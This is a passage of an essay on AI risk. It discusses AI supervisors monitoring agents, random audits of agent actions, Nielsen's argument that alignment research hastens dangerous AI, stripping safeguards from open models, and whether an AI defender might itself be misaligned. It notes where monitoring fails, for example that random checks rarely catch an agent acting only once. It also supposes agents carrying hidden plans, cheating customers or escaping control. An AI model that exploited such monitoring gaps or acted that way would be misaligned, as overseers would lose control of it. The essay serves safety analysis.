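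Developers can reduce these dangers by using supervisors from different companies, trained on different data, and testing whether they miss the same things. They can also have a weaker model watch a stronger one, because a weaker model is less able to carry out a hidden plan, though it may also understand less of what it sees. People can check a random sample of the decisions. If they examine 1% of an agent's actions and recognise any harmful ones they see, an agent that takes 300 harmful actions has about a 95% chance of being caught. Random checks help much less against an agent that needs to act only once.

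Developers can also limit what a supervisor may do. A supervisor that can only raise an alarm may miss an attack or waste people's time, but one that can shut down networks or delete other systems could cause a disaster by itself. The extreme case is the almost unrestricted agent that Gruetzemacher considers for hunting down an escaped AI system.

### Safety research that brings dangerous AI sooner

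Research that makes AI safer often makes it more useful, and so more profitable. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method, which later helped turn text predictors into popular chatbots.

Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that alignment research may be counterproductive. He thinks the basic danger is the power that superhuman AI would give to whoever controls it, whether a person or the AI itself. Such a system might discover a "recipe for ruin", his term for a cheap, simple technology that could kill most of humanity. A well-aligned model would refuse to share it, but other groups could build models that did not refuse, and people can remove the safeguards from models they download. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt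 and colleagues, who spent a few hundred dollars making an open model much more helpful for producing dangerous viruses.

On this view, researchers who make one company's model safe also help AI companies sell more and move faster, so everyone reaches dangerous abilities sooner and has less time to prepare. Nielsen does not deny that AI systems might escape control, and he accepts that alignment work reduces some kinds of risk.

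Whether safety work is worthwhile depends on how much it speeds up AI development. Suppose a research programme lowers the risk from misaligned AI by 2 percentage points but brings superhuman AI forward by a year. If each extra year of preparation would have lowered the risk from misuse by half a point, the programme still reduces the total risk by 1.5 points. If it brought superhuman AI forward by four years, it would not reduce the total risk at all. These numbers are invented, and the true ones would be very hard to measure because companies have many other reasons to hurry. Safety work can also slow a company down. Anthropic, for example, postponed training its next model so that it could strengthen its safeguards.

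Nielsen thinks the best reply is that society will block dangerous uses in other ways, such as by screening DNA orders, and that AI will help. He agrees that this has worked for most technologies and expects it to work for AI at first, but he is unsure whether institutions can keep up if a dangerous discovery comes suddenly.

His argument is more persuasive as advice about what to fund than as a reason to stop alignment research. A misaligned superhuman system could be catastrophic even if no human wanted to misuse it, so alignment work is still needed. But companies already have a commercial reason to fix an agent that cheats customers, whereas nobody makes comparable profits from preventing a pandemic that might never happen. Donors and governments can therefore add more by paying for defences like those in Buterin's programme, which protect people whichever AI system an attacker uses.

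### A defender that could be the threat

An asteroid deflector has no goals, so it can endanger Earth only if a person misuses it or makes a mistake. Its owners can therefore concentrate on guarding it and checking the people who operate it. An AI defender needs the same protection against thieves and careless operators, but it could also be misaligned, and these safeguards would not protect against harm that comes from the AI itself.

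An AI defence can carry more risk of its own than an asteroid deflector can, because the risk it addresses is much larger. If the risk from AI is 10%, as Ord estimates, a defence that halved it would be worth having as long as its own chance of causing a catastrophe was below 5%. That is 5,000 times the limit of 1 in 100,000 for deflecting the large asteroids not yet found. GCRI lists advanced AI among the technologies that could reduce several global risks while creating new ones.

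That calculation assumes that the defender's chance of failing doesn't depend on whether other AI systems are misaligned. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that current training methods produce misaligned superhuman systems, and that a company uses the same methods to train an AI defender. The defender would then be misaligned in exactly the cases where it was needed, so the risk would stay at 10% even if the defender passed every test. If the company found a different method that kept the defender aligned in half of those cases, the risk would fall to 5%.

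Sagan and Ostro's advice to build the defence only after finding the threat is hard to follow with AI. A misaligned agent might give no warning, and nobody could count on having years to train and test a defender once the agent had begun to act. People can still build the less dangerous defences first. Air filters and hand-operated off-switches cannot become misaligned, although a saboteur could use an off-switch to black out a city.
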